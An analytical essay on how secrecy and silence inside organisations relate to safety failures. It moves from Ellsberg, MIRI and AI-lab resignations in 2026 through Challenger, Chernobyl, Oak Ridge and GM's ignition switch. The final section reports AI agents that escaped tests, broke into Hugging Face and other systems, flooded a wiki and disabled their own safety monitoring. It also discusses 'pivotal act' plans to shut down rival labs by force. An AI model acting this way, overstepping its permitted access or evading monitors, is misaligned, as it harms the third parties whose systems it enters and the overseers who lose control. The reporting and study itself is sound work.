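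Daniel Ellsberg, an American military analyst who held high security clearances, described the effect on insiders from experience. In 1971 he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. His memoir *Secrets* (2002) recounts a warning he gave Henry Kissinger in 1968, shortly before Kissinger became national security adviser. Ellsberg told him that he would first be exhilarated by the secret material, then feel foolish for having discussed these subjects without it, and soon think everyone who still lacked it was a fool. Ellsberg added that it might take Kissinger years to notice how often the material was wrong or incomplete.

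Ellsberg warned him that by then he would have trouble learning from anyone without the same clearances. While they spoke, he would be wondering what they would say if they knew what he knew. He would also have to hide his knowledge from them, so he would be managing the conversation instead of listening.

Insiders are sometimes right to discount advice from people who lack an important fact. Ellsberg complained that they also stop listening to people who know far more about a subject than they do. His account is one man's testimony, and he became a famous opponent of government secrecy, but he was describing a habit he had seen in himself and his colleagues. If he's right, the small circle in Kokotajlo's argument about secret AI projects might ignore outside critics even when it could hear them.

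### Research behind closed doors at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies how to make very capable AI do what people intend. In November 2018 it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that MIRI would keep results internal unless it decided to release them. Nate Soares (2018) gave the reasons on behalf of the staff in *2018 update our new research directions*.

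The main worry was that publishing MIRI's research could create an information hazard, because it dealt with basic concepts and nobody could predict what else they might make possible. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic, a method for keeping track of rounding errors, makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so an idea like it would be safe to publish. But probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, and a similar insight might help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it.

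He also thought secrecy would improve the research. Some researchers avoided ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether sharing them would be safe. When MIRI held "closed" retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long approval process, researchers reported that they could think more freely. The retreats worked by creating common knowledge, since each person could rely on the others' silence and knew the others relied on hers. The only evidence for this benefit is what the researchers told MIRI, which had decided to adopt the policy.

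Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks for MIRI, which would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get scientific feedback and persuade donors that the work was worth funding. According to *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field*, nobody really knew what MIRI had tried in some areas of research or why it had failed, so outsiders could neither check its conclusions nor learn from its mistakes.

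Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, gave a much darker account in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a closely connected organisation that ran workshops on reasoning.) She left before MIRI announced its policy, so she was describing earlier secrecy. She says researchers were told not even to ask one another what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might have to reveal that they had one. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

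A colleague's secret project was then a deep secret even to the person at the next desk. MIRI could have let researchers say "I'm on a secret project" and protected the technical ideas almost as well. One argument for stricter rules is that compartmentalisation is easier to establish before anyone has made a dangerous discovery. But an executive who handles every connection between researchers is in much the same position as the manager in the threshold example, and may be the only person who knows when several researchers doubt the same project.

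Taylor disagreed with MIRI's leaders about how soon AI would match human abilities. She says people tried hard to change her mind and discouraged her from publishing a forecast because open discussion might make such AI arrive sooner. Complaining about this was also hard, because it would have meant talking about the institution. She kept quiet for years, partly out of fear, and found it easier to write after one other person, Zoe Curzi, had published a critical account of another group, Leverage Research, and readers had received it well.

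Taylor's most disputed claims concern mental health. She had a psychotic episode involving psychedelic drugs in October 2017, and she connected it and several other people's crises to the atmosphere around MIRI and CFAR. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that most of the people affected had been involved with a different social circle, which was hostile to MIRI and encouraged drug use. He admitted he didn't have hard evidence for every point.

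Alexander's comment changed how readers saw Taylor's account. In her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, she reports that her post had a score of more than 200 before his comment and 61 when she wrote the follow-up, while his comment had 382. She concludes that readers thought he had discredited her. The votes are good evidence of what the forum's readers came to believe, but they can't establish what happened at MIRI.

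Soares also replied. He thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but said that she had misunderstood some of their conversations and that the two of them had regularly miscommunicated. His example concerned a plan for using advanced AI, not the rule against asking about projects. He hesitated to comment because a former employer who answers every criticism may discourage other people from speaking.

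These accounts are testimony, written years after the events by people with a stake in how others judge them. Taylor's description of the rule is the most useful part, because it is specific and she was subject to it. Her account is much weaker evidence about what caused anyone's illness. It also doesn't show pluralistic ignorance at MIRI, because she reports her own disagreement with the leadership and can't say how many silent colleagues shared it. A private survey of the staff in 2017, like the one at Princeton, could have shown how many did.

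The benefit Soares reported and the harm Taylor reported are compatible. Researchers working in secret may feel free to explore technical ideas but much less free to question the reasons for the secrecy.

Social insularity can also narrow a group's beliefs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who live, work and socialise with one another and with their funders in a few cities, and may therefore mistake groupthink for truth. Much of their discussion is on public websites. MIRI belonged to this community, so its staff might have held similar views even without secrecy, because of whom it hired and whom they spent time with.

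### Plans that frighten the neighbours

Some people in this community have discussed a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that would end the danger from uncontrolled AI. In the usual example, a laboratory builds the first safe and very powerful AI, then uses it to shut down every rival project by force. In his reply to Taylor, Soares said he had regularly encouraged all teams trying to build such AI to think concretely about pivotal acts.

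Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that just planning a pivotal act would harm a team long before it could carry one out. The team would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile attitude towards everyone else. Its members would distrust neighbouring institutions and find it hard to cooperate with them in good faith, and those institutions would respond by keeping their distance. As the team grew and its members knew one another less well, a new employee who questioned the plan might sound like an outsider, and colleagues would wonder whether they could trust her with it. If the team acquired a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before rivals could stop it.

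In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch added that rival laboratories would become frightened and hurry to get there first. Even the laboratory's own chief executive would have reason to worry, because an employee willing to attack other companies for the greater good might one day take a copy of the AI and use it against the laboratory. Critch would prefer to show outsiders early evidence of what AI can do, so that several governments and companies could each carry out part of a solution.

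Several readers thought Critch was too optimistic about outsiders. One said that "Humanity should do X" isn't a plan, and that people consider drastic acts because they have given up on persuading institutions such as the United Nations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, criticized Critch's example of a shared solution, a worldwide network of devices that would disable computers running rogue AI. He asked who would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than a pivotal act only because it was vaguer.

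Those objections are mostly about whether Critch's alternative would work. They don't refute his claim that a team planning to attack its neighbours will come to distrust them, and that they will distrust it. But this claim is a prediction that he doesn't test against the history of any real team. He also said that the leading AI companies did not appear to be planning such attacks.

His argument is about hostile intentions, which a team could announce. Secrecy would spread the distrust further, because rivals can't tell which secretive laboratories have a drastic plan and may prepare for the worst from all of them. As Simmel would have predicted, a laboratory that is hiding only an unfinished product could frighten its competitors into rushing.

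### The summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, in a series of posts, accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people saw his posts. Within a week, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself.

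Coxon's most relevant disclosure was his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people "express fear privately", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* reported. He feared that pressure to win the race would lead companies to cut corners. He did not reveal a hidden accident, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors in his four months there, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic*.

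Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called Coxon the tipping point of a "preference cascade". In this reading, which follows Kuran, many employees had long been worried, and Coxon's resignation helped them discover how many others agreed. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly answered that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. An employee who had been afraid to say this would have found it much safer once a senior colleague had.

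There is other evidence that what companies published didn't match what their staff thought. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former OpenAI researcher said the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Suppose researchers write ten optimistic papers and ten worrying ones, and reviewers approve nine of the first group and three of the second. A reader who sees only the published papers would think that three-quarters of the findings were optimistic, and an employee in another department might think so too.

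But people at these companies had already made some of their fears public. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hubinger is a poor example of someone revealing a hidden view, because he commented publicly in 2023 about a magic button to stop progress. If anything remained hidden, it was more likely how strong people's fears were, or how many of their colleagues shared them.

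Many employees may instead have changed their minds. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had learned that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and both had disclosed incidents by the time Coxon resigned. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned a few weeks after Coxon, wrote that AI systems were far more capable and dangerous than even six months earlier. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, agreed with much of Robinson's criticism and said that safety practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough. He also described Robinson as someone who hadn't arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk. Both men's statements, which Mowshowitz quotes, fit a change of view better than an admission of beliefs they already held.

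Mowshowitz himself doubts that the need for more safety expertise was new, and thinks companies should have prepared for these problems earlier. That may well be true, but the cascade explanation depends on what employees did believe, not what they ought to have believed.

Both explanations could be right about different people. Suppose seven worried employees will object only after 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 colleagues, respectively, have objected, so nobody speaks. An accident then alarms one of the two who were waiting for a single colleague, and she objects alone. The others follow in turn until all seven have objected, although the accident changed only one person's mind. Robinson may have been affected in both ways, since he pointed to more dangerous systems and also wrote that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues".

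The dates of the 1,100 signatures would help separate these explanations. If many people signed soon after an incident and before any prominent resignation, the incident probably mattered more. A burst of signatures after a colleague spoke would fit a cascade, although the colleague's argument might have persuaded some of the signers. Anonymous surveys from before and after the summer would be better evidence. In a pure cascade, private answers would stay about the same while public statements changed. If an accident had changed people's minds, their private answers would change too.

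Asking employees now what they believed a year ago would be less reliable. Kuran pointed out that after a revolution, people who sincerely supported the old government have a reason to claim they opposed it all along. Now that worry about AI has become respectable inside these companies, some employees may remember worrying earlier than they did.

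## Have concealment and silence caused safety failures?

People can die when employees keep their doubts about a reactor or a rocket to themselves. Secrecy causes an accident only if someone withholds a fact from a person who could have prevented the accident and would have acted on that fact. Investigators can often show that somebody knew about the hazard, but they find it harder to establish whether anyone hid it on purpose or whether telling the right person would have helped.

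### Scattered warnings

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that large accidents usually build up over years, in what he called an incubation period. Events contradict people's beliefs about a hazard, but different people see different parts of the problem and nobody combines them. Managers may be watching for some other danger, or may dismiss complaints because they come from outsiders.

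One of the disasters he studied happened at Aberfan in Wales on 21 October 1966, when a heap of coal waste slid down a mountain onto a school and nearby houses, killing 116 children and 28 adults. The National Coal Board had tipped the waste over a spring. Local officials had written to the board about the danger to the school, and the heap had slipped once before, in 1963. But the board's engineers concentrated on dangers underground, and the board had no policy for keeping its heaps stable. The official inquiry blamed ignorance and poor communication rather than villainy.

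The disaster did not require anyone to lie, and honest staff would not have been enough to prevent it, because someone also had to be responsible for putting the warnings together. The misleading account came afterwards, when the board's chairman said it had been impossible to know about the spring, although villagers had known about it for years.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed in the cold to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA officials challenged their reasoning, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation after a private discussion. The most senior NASA officials responsible for the launch did not hear about the disagreement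 beforehand.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), based on NASA's records and on interviews, Diane Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules. She had previously studied corporate misconduct and had expected to find some in this case, which looks like managers hiding a known danger to keep to a schedule.

Engineers first saw O-ring damage after a flight in 1981. They analysed it, decided the risk was acceptable, and recorded their reasons in the formal review before the next launch. When later flights came back with worse damage, they repeated the process and accepted that too. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. The engineers kept presenting the damage at reviews rather than hiding it. But under what Vaughan called structural secrecy, officials higher up received shorter summaries and had less time to question them, and the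 rules didn't clearly require anyone to report a dispute that the people below considered settled.

Vaughan's finding implies that an investigator can't infer deception just because engineers knew about a hazard and their director didn't. The hazard may have been left out of a summary that everyone thought was adequate. An investigator needs separate evidence of intent, such as a message proposing to omit the hazard. Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote messages of that kind about the 737 MAX, but Vaughan found no comparable plan at NASA.

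Her interpretation has critics. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his managers in July 1985 that an O-ring failure could be "a catastrophe of the highest order", and he kept blaming them for overruling the engineers. Both accounts could be largely right. Managers who overrule an objection have heard it, so their fault is bad judgment rather than ignorance. Structural secrecy better explains why the officials above them never got to judge the objection themselves.

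### Why employees stay silent

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken's *Organizational Silence* (2000) is about employees who see a problem and say nothing. Morrison and Milliken trace the silence to managers who dislike criticism and believe that employees only look after themselves, that management knows best, and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers make decisions centrally and rarely ask for opinions. Their employees then talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is pointless or risky, even if most have never tried it.

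The article presents a theory without data. In 2003, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, of whom 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear of looking like a troublemaker or complainer. The sample is small, and most workplace concerns have nothing to do with safety. But the interviews suggest that even a penalty as mild as a boss's disapproval can keep people quiet.

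Silence also distorts the figures organisations use to judge their safety. Amy Edmondson found this in a study of drug errors in two hospitals, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). Over six months, investigators recorded errors in eight nursing units by reviewing patients' charts and asking staff. Edmondson separately surveyed the staff about their leaders and teamwork. Units with better leadership had more recorded errors, though she had expected them to have fewer.

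She suspected that nurses in these units were more willing to reveal mistakes. To check, she asked a researcher who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results to observe and interview the staff. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors. With only eight units, chance or differences between patients could explain part of the pattern, and nobody knew how many errors each unit really made. The study therefore shows only that a low count is poor evidence of safety when staff control what gets counted. It doesn't show that better-led units were safer.

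The count of reported errors can be misleading, and checking patients' charts is one way to correct it. Suppose two units each collect error reports from their staff, and an outside reviewer also searches a sample of charts.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that staff reported | 16 | 4 |
| Errors that the reviewer found | 10 | 20 |
| Errors that appear in both lists | 8 | 2 |
| Estimated total | 20 | 40 |

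Unit B probably had about twice as many errors as Unit A, although its staff reported only a quarter as many. Staff in Unit A had reported eight of the ten errors that the reviewer found there, which suggests that they report about 80% of their errors. They made 16 reports, so the unit probably had about 20 errors in total. Staff in Unit B had reported only two of the 20 errors that the reviewer found, or 10%, so their four reports suggest a total of about 40.

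The method assumes that the two lists are independent. If a nurse who hides an error also keeps it off the chart, neither list will include it and the estimate will be too low. A low count of reports can mean that staff are hiding errors, so a rise can be good news. Reports increased after Denmark began protecting aviation staff who reported their own errors, but that doesn't mean flying had become more dangerous.

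### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The most detailed official account of who knew what beforehand is in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It reprints a 1991 report by a Soviet commission.

Operators slow the chain reaction in this type of reactor by pushing in rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the reaction going. At Chernobyl, most rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod came back down, the graphite pushed that water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part arrived. An emergency shutdown could therefore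 increase the power at first.

The effect was dangerous only in certain conditions, such as when nearly all the rods were fully out, as they were during a test on the night of the accident. The operators had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat, but the power fell to 30 and they could only bring it back to 200, with most of the rods withdrawn. The test began at 1:23:04 a.m., and an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button 36 seconds later. Within three seconds, instruments signalled that the power was rising dangerously fast, but the rods needed about 18 seconds to go all the way in.

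Engineers had measured the rod flaw in late 1983, while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and reactor 4 at Chernobyl. The chief designer's organisation told the other plants about it and said it would limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but it never did. According to the IAEA's advisers, many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, and the matter was apparently forgotten.

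An earlier warning had come from Leningrad in November 1975, when a reactor of the same type released radioactive material. A government commission responded by recommending a faster shutdown system, which suggests its members blamed the design. But the official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel, and the people in charge of the other plants weren't told otherwise.

Operators did get a new rule requiring them to shut the reactor down if their margin of control fell below the equivalent of 15 control rods. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the rule was meant to help them keep the power evenly spread through the core. They didn't know that breaking it could make the emergency shutdown dangerous. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes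 to produce a result. A calculation after the accident put the margin at eight rods just before the test began.

The evidence of deliberate secrecy before the accident is mixed. The designers circulated the 1983 finding, so they weren't trying to hide it from the plants, though they failed to follow it up. The false explanation for Leningrad looks more like a cover story. But the Soviet commission doesn't establish who chose that explanation or why, and the IAEA's advisers blame poor communication between the organisations that ran the plants.

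Concealment after the accident is easier to see. In August 1986, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the main cause was "an extremely improbable combination of violations" by the operators (Los Angeles Times, 1986). They didn't mention the rod flaw, although within six weeks of the accident Soviet officials had drawn up a list of safety improvements that included keeping every long rod at least 1.2 metres inside the core. Western analysts worked out the flaw's effect for themselves, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. The chairman of the later Soviet commission told Nuclear Engineering International that the official who appointed him had warned that the investigation could have serious political consequences. Concealment after the accident could not have caused the explosion, but it left the public and foreign regulators with the wrong explanation for at least a year.

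Knowing about the flaw might not have helped the operators by the time one of them pressed the button, because they had no faster way to stop the reactor. To prevent the accident, they would have needed the information an hour or more earlier, when they could have kept some rods partly inserted or abandoned the test. They would probably have taken more care over a rule that protected them from an explosion than over one about spreading the power evenly. But they had broken other rules that night and changed the test as they went, and the IAEA's advisers still called their critical actions "most ill judged".

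The advisers also weren't certain that the rods set off the explosion. They thought that the slowing pumps had already begun to raise the power, and that a pump failure or burst pipe could have caused much the same accident. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, said in Nuclear Engineering International that the power hadn't risen while the pumps slowed. If he was right, the case against the rods is stronger, but he had an interest in blaming the design because a Soviet court had sent him to prison for the accident.

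The designers knew about the flaw for more than two years and didn't fix it, which is a reason not to put too much weight on the operators' lack of information. According to the Soviet commission, even the chief designer's proposed limit, which allowed operators to withdraw 150 rods completely, would have been inadequate. Telling the operators about the flaw would probably have reduced the danger, but replacing the rods would have removed the danger the flaw caused, whether or not the operators understood it.

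### Oak Ridge

The U.S. Army deliberately kept workers ignorant at its wartime plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The plant separated uranium-235, the kind that can explode, from ordinary uranium for the first atomic bombs. The physicist Richard Feynman, who was then working at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, described the situation about thirty years later in *Los Alamos From Below*. He said that senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that those below them didn't know what they were doing at all.

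Los Alamos sent the plant instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, but the staff kept getting the measurements wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting. He saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium dissolved in water and asked whether they would handle purified uranium the same way. When they said yes, he asked whether it would explode.

Army officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb required, and that the plant would never have that much in one place. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, which makes them much better at splitting uranium, so a far smaller amount in water can start a chain reaction. The radiation could kill people nearby, even though the reaction wouldn't flatten the plant as a bomb would.

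Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium the plant could safely keep together, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found that the danger was worse than Segrè had thought, because Segrè had noticed a room full of boxes of uranium but not the boxes stacked on the other side of the same wall. A colonel wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that the staff couldn't follow the rules unless they understood it, and that Los Alamos wouldn't accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless they were told. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then formed groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

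Historians support the general picture. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of a book by Alex Wellerstein, describes how General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, enforced strict compartmentalisation. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge From Nuclear Disaster* dates Feynman's trip to 1944 and places it at Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants. However, Explore Oak Ridge is a local tourism site and may simply be retelling his story.

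But secrecy doesn't explain everything the plant's designers didn't know. In a history of the subject reprinted in *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser 1992), Hugh Paxton points out that they had no safety data because the necessary experiments couldn't start until enough enriched uranium and plutonium had been produced. Los Alamos began measuring sizeable amounts only in late 1944. Before then, even with complete openness, Oak Ridge could have learned about the effect of water and received rough calculations, but not tested limits. The designers of the plutonium processing plant at Hanford, in Washington state, dealt with the same lack of data by leaving generous margins.

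Speed was another cause. The Nuclear Museum reports that the head of the project's medical section considered medicine subordinate to "winning the present war". With that priority, the Army might have neglected some safety work even if everybody had known the physics.

The visit may have prevented an accident, but this is uncertain because none had happened. Feynman said the plant would have blown up if nobody had paid attention, but he was a famous storyteller describing his own success. The hazard was real, though. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* lists a chain reaction at Y-12 in June 1958, after wash water got into a uranium solution. It involved 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235, about an eighth of what the Army thought a bomb would need, as Feynman remembered it.

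Specialists had understood the physics for years by 1958, so the accident also shows that understanding it wasn't enough to ensure safety. Louis Slotin's death at Los Alamos in 1946 is a starker example. Slotin was an expert who advised the Oak Ridge team on its experiments. He was bringing a ball of plutonium close to a chain reaction by hand when a piece of equipment slipped. Paxton attributes the manual method to wartime urgency. After Slotin's accident, the laboratory controlled such experiments remotely.

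Of these cases, Oak Ridge gives the clearest evidence that staff would have used the missing information, because they behaved differently once they had it. Their reaction also supports Feynman's objection to rules given without reasons, of which Chernobyl's 15-rod limit is another example.

Feynman tells a similar story about young engineers at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to explain the project to them, they solved nine problems in three months and found quicker ways to correct their own mistakes. He had also just replaced a supervisor who was neglecting the group, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

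### General Motors

In 2014, GM recalled 2.6 million small cars because the key turned too easily in the ignition. A bump or a heavy key ring could switch off the engine while the car was moving, which also disabled the power steering, anti-lock brakes and airbags. GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

GM's engineers knew about the stalling by 2004, when the company began selling the Chevrolet Cobalt, one of the affected cars, but they classed it as an inconvenience. The internal investigation, in a passage quoted by the Center for Auto Safety (2014), found that staff generally didn't think stalling was a safety problem, because a driver could still steer to the side of the road. But a driver who failed to do so might crash without an airbag. According to ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*, GM's staff didn't connect the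 loose switch with the airbags that had failed to inflate. GM had a copy of a 2007 crash report in which a Wisconsin state trooper made the connection.

GM had a committee that was supposed to prevent the kind of failure Turner described. According to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), the committee drew engineers from across the vehicle's systems because they should have been able to tell when a problem in one part affected another. They considered solutions to the switch problem but missed its effect on the airbags.

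GM also made deliberate choices about what to write down. It wrote in a draft service bulletin that the cars could "stall", but removed the word before sending the bulletin to dealers and the regulator, NHTSA, in December 2005. CNN's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that employees habitually avoided words that might attract the regulator's attention. The omission could also have hurt GM's customers, since a mechanic searching for bulletins about stalling might not have found this one.

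GM's list of words to avoid comes from a 2008 training session. It had 68 entries, including "safety" and "chaotic", according to the Associated Press' *GM recall investigation reveals banned words*. Engineers were to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect", and "condition" instead of "problem". The banned terms also included "widow-maker" and "Hindenburg", according to Fox Business' *GM to engineers*.

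A manager skimming files written this way would have had trouble finding the urgent cases, because "does not perform to design" could describe either a dim dashboard light or a disabled airbag. A lawyer could defend some of the advice, since a plaintiff could quote an engineer who called a rattling cup holder a "defect", and precise language is usually more useful than "Hindenburg". The training came too late to explain why engineers had misjudged the switch in 2004 and 2005.

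Some GM employees took no notes at safety meetings because they thought the company's lawyers didn't want any. Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, which quotes the investigation, reports that Valukas called this belief an urban myth. If no lawyer gave the order, the employees were protecting the company from a penalty without being asked. Because they took no notes, later investigators had no record of who had known what.

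One engineer delayed the diagnosis by years when he approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing its part number. Investigators couldn't understand why newer Cobalts had fewer airbag failures than older ones. An expert hired by the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took the switches apart and revealed the change in 2013. The engineer had denied under oath that he knew about the change, although he had signed the approval.

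In a press release reposted by the car website The Gentleman Racer, GM said the ignition switch investigation had found "no conspiracy or cover-up", and that 15 employees had left and five more had faced discipline. Anton Valukas, who led the investigation, chaired a law firm that already worked for GM. Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014) summarises his findings as a series of blunders. In one, a safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company car park. Valukas found that top executives had known few details.

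GM's failure probably began as structural secrecy, but in its final two years it became concealment. In a May 2014 consent order with NHTSA, GM admitted that it had failed to report the defect on time, and it paid a $35 million penalty. In a September 2015 agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted that it had concealed the defect from NHTSA from about the spring of 2012 until February 2014, and it forfeited $900 million.

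Until about 2012, most of the engineers who could have fixed the switch didn't understand that it disabled the airbags. Knowing this would very likely have changed the outcome, because they had rejected fixes in 2005 over cost and delay, and that decision would have been hard to defend for a safety defect. After 2012, regulators and drivers still didn't know. A prompt recall then could have saved some of the people who crashed over the next two years, but not those who had already died.

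NHTSA might have acted sooner if GM's 2005 bulletin had said "stall", because the wording GM chose made the danger less noticeable. But that wording doesn't fully explain why the agency didn't act. NHTSA had its own information about airbag failures, and in 2007 its staff considered investigating the Cobalt's airbags and decided not to.

### Accidents that didn't happen

Chernobyl, Oak Ridge and GM are in this section because something went wrong or nearly did. They help explain how secrecy can contribute to an accident, but cases chosen this way are a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

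Known cases can make secrecy look more dangerous than it is, because an accident usually exposes a secret project, while projects that go well can stay hidden. Suppose three of 300 secret projects have serious accidents, and open projects of the same kind have them at the same rate of 1%, so secrecy makes no difference. If outsiders learn about 50 of the secret projects, including all three failures, they will calculate an accident rate of 6% and conclude that secrecy is six times as dangerous as openness.

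The engineers who argued against launching Challenger ran into a related problem. When they and NASA's officials discussed whether cold weather harmed the O-rings, they looked mainly at flights that had come back with damage. Some of those launches had been cold and some warm, so the effect of cold wasn't obvious. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights, which would have made the engineers' case. Only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above had damaged O-rings, but every colder launch did.

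A similar comparison for secrecy would need projects that kept warnings compartmentalised and had no accident. The Manhattan Project provides some examples. It ran several enormous plants under strict secrecy, and Schlesser's manual includes Paxton's judgment that everything in the wartime programme worked. The Soviet Union was also running more than a dozen reactors of the Chernobyl type in 1986, and the others didn't explode, though most of their operators were no better informed. Ignorance therefore had to combine with a badly run test to cause the Chernobyl explosion. It could still have been dangerous elsewhere, since even a one-in-fourteen chance of an explosion would be appalling.

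Hindsight makes scattered warnings look clearer than they were. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 by asking people about a city deciding whether to pay for flood protection. Some participants judged the decision in advance, and only about a quarter thought the risk justified the cost. Others learned that the city had declined and a flood had followed. More than half of them found the city negligent, although they had the same information about the risk as the first group.

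Investigators who search GM's files for the word "stall" know which complaints to read, but the engineers in 2005 had to pick them out from thousands about parts that turned out to be harmless. A fairer test would be to give experienced engineers all the complaints from 2005, without telling them what happened, and see whether they singled out the ignition switch.

Secrecy can also keep accidents out of the record, which makes secret work look safer than it is. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym in the Urals, and the authorities evacuated about 10,000 people from the contaminated area over the next two years. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, but the Soviet government didn't admit to it until 1989.

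## When an AI company's systems cause harm, who finds out and when?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that AI agents ran from start to finish. An agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a command line. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agents they were. It thought somebody might have bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used a freely downloadable one. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and that they had escaped from a test.

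At Cruise and Boeing, employees knew a relevant fact that regulators didn't know. A company that runs thousands of AI agents may not know what they have done, so a late announcement alone doesn't show that anyone kept a secret. We also need to know when the company found out.

The table gives dates for five cases from 2026 in which agents used other people's systems or accounts without approval. "Unknown" means none of the sources named below gives a date.

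| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face users' accounts | 13 and 26 May | A team saw forbidden internet access around 26 May; when OpenAI traced it to these accounts is unknown | Unknown | By 26 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
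| OpenAI: German-language wiki | Unknown | Reportedly weeks before the public | Unknown | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI: US government websites | Summer | Unknown | Unknown | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | July | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |

The dates for Hugging Face come mostly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes the wiki case. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a site for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

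Reports differ on how serious the government case was. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes agents that "hacked into or meddled with" the websites, while the Associated Press wrote that they "probed" them. Anthropic's case involved misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

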